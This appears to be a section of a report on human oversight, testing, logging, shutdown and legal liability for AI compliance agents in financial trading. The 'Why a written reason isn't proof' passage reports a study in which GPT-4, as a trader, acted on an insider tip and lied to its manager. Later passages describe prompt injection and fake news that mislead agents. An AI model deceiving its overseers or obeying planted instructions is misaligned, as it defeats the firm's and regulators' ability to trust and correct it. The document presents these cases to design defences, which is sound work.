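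*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a task closer to compliance work. The workers checked figures, labelled as AI output, against tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a compliance officer may spot a wrong date in an agent's summary but miss a wrong reading of the client's mandate.

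How much people defer to AI may depend on whether its judgement is too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece (Monash University, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*). When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from AI. The label made no comparable difference when the score was too lenient. If compliance officers behaved the same way, they would be more reluctant to clear an innocent trader flagged by an AI agent than one flagged by a colleague.

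Other studies find little automation bias, or find that people reject correct advice too often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Only 3.9% of one group and 9.0% of the other followed incorrect advice, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected the decisions.

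The difference may depend on who the reviewers are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of the studies it collected showed automation bias and four did not. Those four all used experts doing work that matched their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Compliance officers are experts with a lot at stake, so they should do better than online workers, although the radiologists were experts too.

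Better agents may also make reviewers less careful. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show how a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions, because the person has less reason to pay attention.

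### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two well-documented failures show what happens when people don't act on warnings. Both involved ordinary software and began with a mistake rather than market abuse.

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to the market. From 27 July 2012, Knight copied the code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. After a later change, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

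Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million.

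Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The positions were in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen raised no automated alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

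Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check on orders leaving the router, no automatic stop linked to the firm's capital, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also found that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the losses.

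### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

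The trader checked one field to confirm the value. Because a price feed was down, the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. A trader can override only the soft blocks. A warning at the bottom of the list was about the basket's total value, but because of the missing prices it showed only that the total could not be found.

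The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". After the next system blocked another $7 billion, an algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the day.

Within six seconds, the software had sent 284 alerts about very large orders to a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate the alerts. Automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders during execution, but a second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

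By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 a risk screen showed a large short position where the trader expected a long one, and at 09:10:30, after several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes. The firm lost $48 million.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Both regulators criticised the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value, though Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. They also criticised the design of the pop-up, the weak monitoring and a $2 billion limit on single orders, which they considered too high. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020,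 early in the pandemic, and hadn't reviewed it since.

Neither regulator explains why the trader ignored the warnings, but habit probably played a part. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trader on the same desk closed a similar warning in November 2020 and said that traders frequently received it. In August 2020, internal auditors found that nobody checked whether overrides of soft blocks in this order system were appropriate.

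### What would have prevented the losses

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Little benefit before the opening, because the emails already named the fault. Comparing orders entering and leaving the router would have revealed it once trading began | Little benefit, because the software raised 711 warnings. A working price feed might have shown the trader the true value |
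| Better routing of alerts | Staff could have had up to 89 minutes to fix the fault before trading | Someone could have cancelled the orders up to 14 minutes earlier |
| Firmer blocks | A capital limit linked to the router would have cut the trading short | A limit on the basket's total value would have stopped every order |

In both cases, the software had detected the problem before the first bad trade, so a more accurate detector would only have added another warning. An agent might have helped by combining the messages into one alert, such as "This basket is worth $444 billion", which would have been much harder to dismiss than 711 lines. But an ordinary hard block would have helped more, since it doesn't depend on anybody reading it.

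These cases probably understate the value of detection in general, because they became public through enormous losses. Manipulation that no system detects produces no such losses to expose it, so a firm needs better detectors for that kind of violation.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Showing the evidence before the agent's recommendation has the best experimental support. The officer would see the orders and messages and enter a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had to decide before seeing an AI system's advice relied on it less. The officer also needs to be able to search the records directly, because the agent may have left out an important one.

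The agent's explanations are a less certain remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that these evaluators disagreed with the algorithm only slightly more often but chose better cases to override, mostly ones where its reasons were inconsistent. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. For a trading alert, a link to the client's message is therefore likely to be more useful than a long argument about it.

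Requiring written reasons for only one decision can discourage officers from making it. Beck and colleagues asked half their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. Those participants reported fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but in surveillance an accepted error may mean a missed violation. A firm should therefore ask for reasons of similar length whether the officer closes an alert or escalates it. The experiment didn't test whether writing reasons improves a decision, so the main argument for requiring them is that others can check them later.

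A second reviewer makes most sense for overrides, which should be few. RTS 6 already requires a similar double check before an algorithmic trading firm sends a blocked order. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad orders, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake. The second reviewer should therefore start from the order and the limits, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

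Planted test cases show whether reviewers are really checking the agent's recommendations. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting artificial attacks into a cybersecurity team's normal alerts and measuring how accurately the analysts report them. A compliance department could plant 50 cases a year in which the agent wrongly recommends closing the alert. If reviewers catch 40, their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error from about 66% to 90%. This rate is the r in the earlier formula for escalation. If r were 40%, each review would prevent half as much loss on average as at 80%.

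The cases have to look real, and the firm must remove them before anyone reports them to a regulator. They can also serve as training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers practise on known-wrong cases. That goes further than the EU's AI Act, which asks providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains.

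The evidence for limiting workload is only indirect, and comes mainly from the finding that loan officers added less when tired. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alert can read 36 in six hours, but none of these studies establishes a safe daily number. A firm could look for its own limit by comparing how many planted test cases reviewers catch early and late in a shift. Grouping related alerts would also help, provided the most serious problem appears in the group's title.

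There is least evidence on pressure from the trading desk, though the risk is easy to see. A trader whose order is on hold may be losing money every minute and may know who is holding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career when managers measure throughput. For compliance officers, this means that the head of the desk shouldn't influence their pay and managers shouldn't judge them by how many alerts they close. The firm can also record every request from a trader to hurry or reverse a decision. If the supervisor who can release an order earns a bonus from the desk's profits, somebody outside the desk should approve the release.

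Paying reviewers for accuracy may not be enough. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

### When the reviewer nearly always agrees

An officer who agrees with the agent 98% of the time may still improve safety, although critics of human review argue that such an officer only adds delay. In the earlier example, an agent dismissed 61 alerts, one of which was real. A perfect reviewer would agree with 60 of the dismissals, or 98%, and catch a violation that would otherwise go uninvestigated, while a reviewer who never read anything would agree with all 61. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether review adds safety, but planted cases can distinguish the two reviewers. Lu likewise found that the gains in lending came from a relatively small set of cases in which people corrected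 the algorithm.

The critics have a better case when people review only the alerts that the agent escalates. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When they had time to review every alert instead of 12% of them, the rate of false alarms that led to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismissed some real ones. In trading, this kind of review would protect innocent traders and lawful orders but catch fewer violations, and to catch more, people would have to look at what the agent dismissed.

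Reviewers also contribute more when they know something the software doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. Loan officers also contributed more when they collected information that wasn't in the numbers. A compliance officer who knows that a client always cancels by phone can explain a pattern that looks suspicious in the order records.

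If reviewers have no such knowledge and catch almost none of the planted cases, the critics are right about that group of alerts. The firm should then redesign the review or, if the law doesn't require human analysis, drop it and spend the time on alerts where people do find mistakes.

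## Testing, recording and shutting down the compliance agent

Reviewers correct an agent's mistakes one alert at a time. The firm also has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use, notice if it gets worse, and be able to switch it off without leaving orders unchecked.

### What regulators expect

In December 2025, FINRA suggested that brokers have business and technology experts approve each use of generative AI, test its privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and keep monitoring its prompts and outputs. It mostly raised questions about agents, such as how to monitor their access to systems and track their actions. The December 2026 report is more specific. According to Almazora, it suggests keeping agents out of trading systems, giving them narrow system access, logging their activity in detail and establishing clear authority to shut them down. These are suggestions, but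 a broker that ignored them might find it harder to show that its supervisory system was "reasonably designed".

Banks had a more detailed standard, known as SR 11-7, from 2011 until 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for departing from it.

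SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, which describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical theory behind it. If a bank ran all the detectors in the ReguBench test, the guidance would therefore cover the logistic regression but not the hand-written rules or the language models.

A bank still has to control an agent that the guidance excludes. The footnote tells banks to rely on their general risk management, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are not exempt from risk management. Regulators can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices". The three agencies plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, but hadn't done so by 9 July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

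SR 26-2 doesn't cover brokers and asset managers outside banking groups. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles do apply to AI models that inform business decisions, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on AI trading agents.

### Tests before the agent goes live

Even where SR 26-2 doesn't apply, its advice on validation is a sensible starting point. A firm should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the firm should limit what the model does until the tests are complete. A firm that has approved an agent to monitor share trading should test it again before using it to monitor bond trading.

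A firm can test the agent on past cases by giving it the records as they stood on the day of the alert, without the outcome, and comparing its conclusions with those of experienced staff. The only violations in these cases are ones that somebody caught, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the agent would catch the kinds that the old system missed.

The model may also have memorized the outcome of a public case. Ren and colleagues review a study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, which found that language models recalled exact economic figures from before their training cutoff, even when told not to, and identified masked company names and dates from small clues. An agent tested on purchases made before a famous takeover may therefore have memorized the takeover already. Unpublished cases from the firm's own files make a fairer test.

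Staff can test for violations that the archive lacks by planting made-up ones in a copy of real trading data, such as a purchase split between three accounts or the use of options to bet on a restricted company. If the agent catches all of 50 planted cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent would miss no more than about 6% of similar ones. Real violations may differ from the planted ones, so the agent could miss more of them.

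Testing the agent on ordinary trading shows how many false alerts it will raise. The sample should include quiet days and every important type of client, because all the false alerts may involve one type of client, as Nandi and colleagues found.

Finally, the agent should run alongside the system it is meant to replace, with only the old system's alerts taking effect. This also gives a rough estimate of how many violations both miss. Suppose that after three months the old system has found 15 violations and the agent 16, with 12 in common. The agent found 12 of the old system's 15, or 80%. If it also finds 80% of all other violations, the total is 16 / 0.8 = 20. Together the two systems found 19, so they missed about one.

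That estimate is probably too low, because well-hidden violations tend to escape both systems and make the overlap look better than it should. The trial still gives staff a short list of disagreements to investigate, and those are usually the most informative cases.

### What a random sample can show

Once the agent is in use, its most dangerous mistakes will be among the alerts it closes, so people need to recheck some of them. Suppose it closes 10,000 alerts in a month, and staff recheck 300 at random without finding an error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct closures would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that is

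0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, so the agent may have wrongly closed up to 100 alerts. (When a sample contains no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 160 alerts. These bounds also depend on staff recognising every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, the bound after a sample in which they find no errors is about 1.25%, or 125 alerts.

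A firm might accept that for late forms. But suppose that five of the 10,000 closed alerts were real insider dealing and all the other closures were correct. The agent's error rate would be only 0.05%, and the chance that the sample contained at least one of the five would be about

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%.

If the agent made the same mistakes every month, it would take an average of seven months for one to appear in the sample.

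Targeted checks find such errors sooner. Suppose all five are among 400 closed alerts about trades shortly before takeover announcements. If staff take 200 of their 300 checks from that group, they have a 97% chance of drawing at least one of the five. That leaves 100 checks for the other 9,600 alerts. If those checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate in that group would now be about 3%, or 280 alerts. A firm that wants both a high chance of catching the targeted errors and a tighter bound on the rest needs more checks.

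Targeting works only if someone has guessed where the serious errors are. Planted violations can test the agent in other areas, including on types of abuse so rare that a year's alerts may not include a single case.

### JPMorgan and the orders nobody monitored

Rechecking closed alerts can't reveal an order that never reached the surveillance system. From 2014 to 2021, billions of order messages from one US futures exchange were missing from JPMorgan's surveillance data, according to the CFTC (2024). The bank hadn't configured some data feeds to deliver complete data. It said the missing messages came largely from three big algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange.

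JPMorgan checked every quarter whether some of its surveillance data was complete, but it left out data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed this was a "golden source" that needed no testing. The bank discovered gaps in its surveillance data in 2021 while connecting a new exchange. The OCC (2024) found that the gaps affected at least 30 trading venues worldwide.

On 14 March 2024 the OCC fined the bank $250 million, and the Federal Reserve (2024) fined its parent company about $98.2 million for inadequate monitoring between 2014 and 2023. In May the CFTC fined the group's brokerage arm $200 million but deducted $100 million for payments to the other two regulators, which brought the total to about $448 million.

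The brokerage arm admitted the extent and causes of the gaps. The OCC also required the bank to seek the OCC's agreement before adding trading venues and to hire an independent assessor. JPMorgan told the CFTC that it had fixed the gaps by 2023. PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade* reports that the OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026, after concluding that the bank's safety and legal compliance no longer required it.

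The CFTC and the OCC penalised the missing surveillance itself, and neither alleged in its announcement that the unmonitored orders were manipulative. A more accurate detector would still have missed those orders because the data was incomplete, and a language model's fluent summary of that data could even have hidden the gap.

Ordinary code can detect when a feed fails to deliver messages to the agent. Each day it can compare the number of messages each exchange sent with the number that reached the agent, and raise an alert if they differ. The exchange's count has to come by a route other than the feed, since the feed may be broken. Staff can also put a marked test record into each feed and confirm that it reaches the agent.

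### What to record about each decision

A firm needs enough records to work out later what the agent did. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. For trading agents, they look for time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

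The same test suits a compliance agent. Suppose the agent closed the earlier spoofing alert because the client had withdrawn the large order in a chat message.

| What the firm keeps | Example | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The client's message, with the times it was sent and retrieved | Whether the agent had the message when it decided |
| Tool calls | Searches of chats and order records, with their results | Whether the agent looked for similar cancellations |
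| Instructions and model | The full prompt, the settings and the model version | Whether a later change explains a different answer |
| Output | The decision, the stated reason and any probability | Whether the software carried out that decision |
| Authority | The rule that lets the agent close this type of alert, and who approved it | Whether the agent exceeded its powers |
| Human intervention | The name, time and reason for any approval or override | Who took over the decision |

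The software that carries out the agent's actions should write this log, and the agent should be unable to edit it, because otherwise the log is only the agent's own account of what it did.

An agent's logs can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed runs whose logs showed a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero for Claude models, although the software had never sent that setting. When the software couldn't read a model's answer on a compliance alert, it recorded "investigate" without marking this as a default, so a firm with such a log would attribute to the agent decisions it never made.

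Recording the authority for an action is most useful if code also enforces that authority. Ren and colleagues describe a design by Gong, Samawi and Medda in which an agent can only propose a transaction. Ordinary code checks the agent's identity, limits and approvals, then issues a single-use permission for that transaction. In a small test, this design accepted none of 36 unauthorised actions and all 8 valid ones. An agent with the rules only in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36 unauthorised actions.

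The law is less clear about how long to keep all this. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can restore altered ones. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but it doesn't list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. According to Ren and colleagues, neither text makes clear whether a firm has to keep prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning as records. The simplest policy is to keep them for as long as the rest of the file on the alert, which is five years for suspicious orders in the EU.

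### Why a written reason isn't proof

The agent's stated reason is the easiest part of the log to read but the least reliable. In *Strategic Deception*, an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, GPT-4, now an old model, acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. Explanations can also be unreliable without deceit. AlMarri and colleagues asked language models which inputs mattered in financial classification tasks and found that their explanations didn't match the inputs that had driven their answers.

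The reason an agent gives for closing an alert can be true without being the actual cause. For example, the client may have withdrawn the order by chat, as the agent says, but the agent may have closed the alert because it closes nearly every alert about that client. The compliance officer can confirm the chat message from the original records, but those records don't show whether the message affected the agent's decision.

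The firm can partly test the agent's stated reason by rerunning the case several times with the message and several times without it. If the agent closes the alert every time in both versions, the message probably wasn't necessary for the decision. If it closes the alert only when the message is there, the stated reason is more credible.

Written reasons are still useful because they give a reviewer specific facts to check. Ren and colleagues recommend that every statement in them cite the record it is based on. This makes it harder for an agent to invent a client's message, because it has to link to the original.

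### What replaying a decision can show

Replaying means running the agent again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the original record. If the agent searches today's files, its answer may differ because the data has changed since the original run. To test the agent itself, the firm has to supply the search results from that run. Even then, the agent may make a search it didn't make the first time, so the firm needs a rule for searches with no stored result.

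Khatchadourian measured how often older models acted the same way when given the same task again. In the compliance part of the study, agents investigated 50 invented transaction alerts using three tools (a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score), then chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three of its runs on 41 alerts, but used the same sequence of tools on only 22. Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated its decision on 34. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated both its decision and its tool sequence on all 50, even over eight runs.

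To compare models this way, each model must be run the same number of times, because every extra run is another chance for the answers to differ. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that all its answers match is 73% for three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) but only 43% for eight.

A firm that compares only an agent's final decisions can also miss important differences between runs. In another of Khatchadourian's tasks, an agent had to deal with a trade record with a negative price. It chose to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called the tool for escalating to a person in only one.

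An agent that repeats a decision is not necessarily right. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian's follow-up study, points out that the agent may overlook the same fact each time. Replay is most useful for finding doubtful cases. If an agent closed an alert but escalates it in three of ten reruns, a person should review the alert.

### Supplier updates and drift

A supplier may update the hosted model behind an agent without notice, so the firm may be using a version it has not tested. A contract can require notice or a fixed version, but the firm should also run its own tests.

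Suppose a firm keeps 500 past alerts with known answers and runs the agent on them every week. After an update, the agent gets 15 wrong that it used to get right, and 5 right that it used to get wrong, so its score falls by two percentage points. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the agent has probably become worse. The number of changed answers alone would be weak evidence, because answers can change without an update, as Claude Sonnet 4's decisions did on 9 of 50 alerts.

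The firm should also look at which answers changed. If the 15 new errors are all insider dealing cases, the firm should immediately withdraw the agent's power to close such alerts, even if the agent's overall score is still high. An edited prompt, a new data source or a new tool needs the same tests as a new model.

Performance can also decline while the model stays the same, which is usually called drift. Traders adopt new slang, clients start using new products, and manipulators learn what the agent misses. The weekly test won't detect this if its 500 alerts never change, so staff should keep adding recent ones. A sudden change in the share of alerts the agent closes, such as a rise from its usual 60% of spoofing alerts to 75%, is also a sign that either the trading or the agent has changed.

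### Independence from the desk and the trading model

The trading desk shouldn't control the agent that checks it. Traders can report false alerts, but if they could edit the agent's instructions or raise its thresholds, they could suppress inconvenient alerts. SR 26-2 uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. For a compliance agent, the reviewers could be a risk team that didn't build the agent and whose bonuses don't depend on the desk's profits. A small firm may have to use an outside consultant.

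If an AI agent also does the trading, it and the compliance agent should have separate instructions, memory and access rights. Some experimental trading systems include a risk manager as one of several cooperating agents. In tests by Na and colleagues, which Ren and colleagues review, attackers who manipulated the risk manager could reverse its decision on more than 95% of the days on which an attack was possible. A firm shouldn't count this kind of risk manager as its independent check.

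Ren and colleagues also recommend that an AI auditor use a different model family from the agent it audits, because models from the same family may miss the same problems. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in compliance. In the basic version of Luo and colleagues' order-checking test, a DeepSeek monitor that checked a DeepSeek trader's orders ranked third of four, ahead of Kimi K3. A firm should therefore choose the more accurate model for the check and treat a different supplier as an extra advantage.

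### Text that the agent can't trust

A compliance agent reads chats, emails and news, and some of that text comes from the people it monitors. A trader who knows this could write a message that makes a suspicious cancellation look like a client's request, or try to give the agent instructions.

Experiments show that altered or fake news can mislead trading systems. In *Adversarial News*, a study that Ren and colleagues cover, researchers altered headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. This fooled FinBERT, a language model for financial text, 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the method. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu and colleagues generated fake financial news, and 26.7% of the items changed an agent's trade. Neither experiment tested a compliance agent.

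The agent should treat everything it reads as evidence and never as an instruction. Because a language model may not follow that rule, ordinary code also has to limit what the agent can do. For example, if the agent has no power to release orders, a message asking it to release one is harmless. When a decision depends on a message, the software can check the message's sender and time in the original messaging system.

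False information is more harmful if the agent remembers it. Suppose the agent stores a note that one trader's clients usually cancel by phone, and then uses the note to close 30 alerts. If the note turns out to be false, the firm has to reopen all 30, and it can find them only if the log records which decisions used the note.

### Switching the agent off

Stopping a compliance agent removes a check, so the firm has to decide in advance what replaces it. This differs from stopping a trading algorithm, which is usually the safe choice and for which RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill function.

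The compliance officer and the technology manager on duty should each be able to switch the agent off at any hour without the other's approval. Traders and their supervisors should be able to report a fault but not switch the agent off, since they could otherwise remove the check just before a doubtful trade. Restarting the agent can take longer. The agent should first pass the weekly test again, and someone who didn't build it should then approve the restart.

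The firm often needs to remove only one of the agent's powers. If the agent is closing too many alerts, staff can stop it from closing any but let it keep gathering evidence. If it is placing hundreds of unnecessary holds, they can limit it to raising alerts.

When the agent is fully off, the fixed-rule checks on position limits, order sizes and the restricted list should continue, so they must run on separate software. Orders that depend on the agent's reading of a vague mandate should wait for a supervisor. Surveillance alerts should go straight to people, as they did before the firm had an agent.

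At the broker with 100 alerts a day, the agent had been closing 61. If it is off for five trading days, staff have 305 more alerts to read, which takes about 51 hours at ten minutes each. A firm that has cut its compliance staff because of the agent may not have those hours. It should rehearse the shutdown at least once a year to find out whether it does, and so that staff don't have to improvise, as Knight Capital's staff had to.

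The firm also has to review the alerts the agent closed before anyone noticed the fault. If staff take half a month to discover a bad update, an agent that closes 10,000 alerts a month may have closed 5,000 in that time. Rereading them all would take more than 800 hours, so staff should start with those about suspected insider dealing and manipulation.

After a firm retires an agent, it may be unable to replay the agent's decisions, because the supplier can withdraw the model. Staff should therefore run any replays they need for open investigations before retiring the agent, and store the logs in a form that people can read without it.

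## Responsibility of the firm and its software supplier

If a violation reaches the market despite these tests and records, regulators and clients can take action against the firm, its staff and, in a few situations, the company that supplied the agent, but not against the agent itself.

### Why the software isn't liable

Only a legal person can owe a duty or pay a penalty. The Securities Exchange Act, the main US statute on brokers and trading, defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body. US agency law, which determines when one party's acts bind another, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw.

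Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. In 2024, the airline in effect told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

An agent can't be a supervisor. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a broker to assign each trader to a registered representative or a principal (a manager registered to supervise). A current language model could probably pass the qualifying exams, but FINRA registers only people. Penalties wouldn't work on software because the firm would pay any fine and could replace a suspended program the same day.

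### Two different charges

Suppose the trader in the earlier alert was spoofing, and the agent closed 12 alerts about the cancelled orders in one month. A regulator could charge the firm over the spoofing or over the failure to catch it.

Most fraud and manipulation charges in the United States require a particular state of mind. Spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order, and fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 requires an intent to deceive or at least recklessness. The trader's intent can count as the firm's, because an employer can be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. An agent that overlooks manipulation has not itself manipulated the market, so its mistake matters little to this charge.

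A regulator can prove a failure to supervise without proving intent. It has to show that the firm's supervision was unreasonable, and here the 12 closed alerts could be the main evidence. JPMorgan's penalties, for example, were for gaps in its surveillance, not for manipulation.

Intent matters less in the EU and the UK, even for the underlying violation. Regulators there can fine a firm whose orders gave a misleading signal about demand, without proving that anyone meant to mislead, though criminal charges are harder to prove. Separately, firms must have effective systems for detecting suspicious orders.

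Clients can also claim for a broken mandate, usually without proving intent. In the earlier example, two simultaneous orders left a fund holding $10.4 million of a share when its limit was $10 million. If the share falls 20% before the manager sells the excess, the client has lost $80,000 on shares it had told the manager not to hold. The manager normally has to repay that, unless the contract limits its liability to negligence or worse.

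### Whose knowledge counts as the firm's

Under the Exchange Act, an employer can face a penalty of up to three times an employee's profit if it "knew or recklessly disregarded" that the employee was likely to trade illegally and didn't take appropriate steps. That state of mind is harder to establish when only an AI agent has seen the evidence. If an agent concludes on Monday that an employee has been buying shares before takeover bids, and the alert is still in a queue when the employee does it again on Thursday, it isn't clear whether the firm knew.

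To decide what a company knew, courts usually look for a person whose knowledge counts as the company's. Two investment staff at Meridian, a fund manager, secretly used its money to buy a stake in a New Zealand company. In 1995 the Privy Council in London treated what one of them knew as Meridian's knowledge, although the board knew nothing. A US appeals court had gone further in 1987, in a case about unreported cash withdrawals, by letting a jury add together what several employees of the Bank of New England knew. But in securities fraud cases, many American courts look for at least one person with the required state of mind.

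None of these cases involved knowledge that existed only in software. The closest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. The court examined what B2C2's programmer had known and expected, mainly when writing the program, and ruled against Quoine.

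That approach suits a program like B2C2's, which the court stressed did only what its programmer specified. It suits a language model much less well, because the people who set up a compliance agent can't foresee what it will conclude about a particular employee. A court that looked only at their knowledge would therefore find that the firm knew nothing on Monday.

The firm might still have been reckless. If managers knew that serious alerts routinely waited for days and did nothing about it, a regulator could argue that they had disregarded an obvious risk. The argument is weaker if the alert was one of the first to wait that long, or if the agent gave the case a low score. Neither the Exchange Act nor Rule 3110 specifies when an agent's conclusion becomes the firm's knowledge.

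Whether anyone "knew" matters less for a supervision charge, because the regulator can ask what a reasonable system would have done with the alert. Rule 3110 requires brokers to review certain trades for signs of insider dealing and manipulation, and to promptly investigate any that may break the law. An unread alert is strong evidence that the firm didn't investigate promptly.

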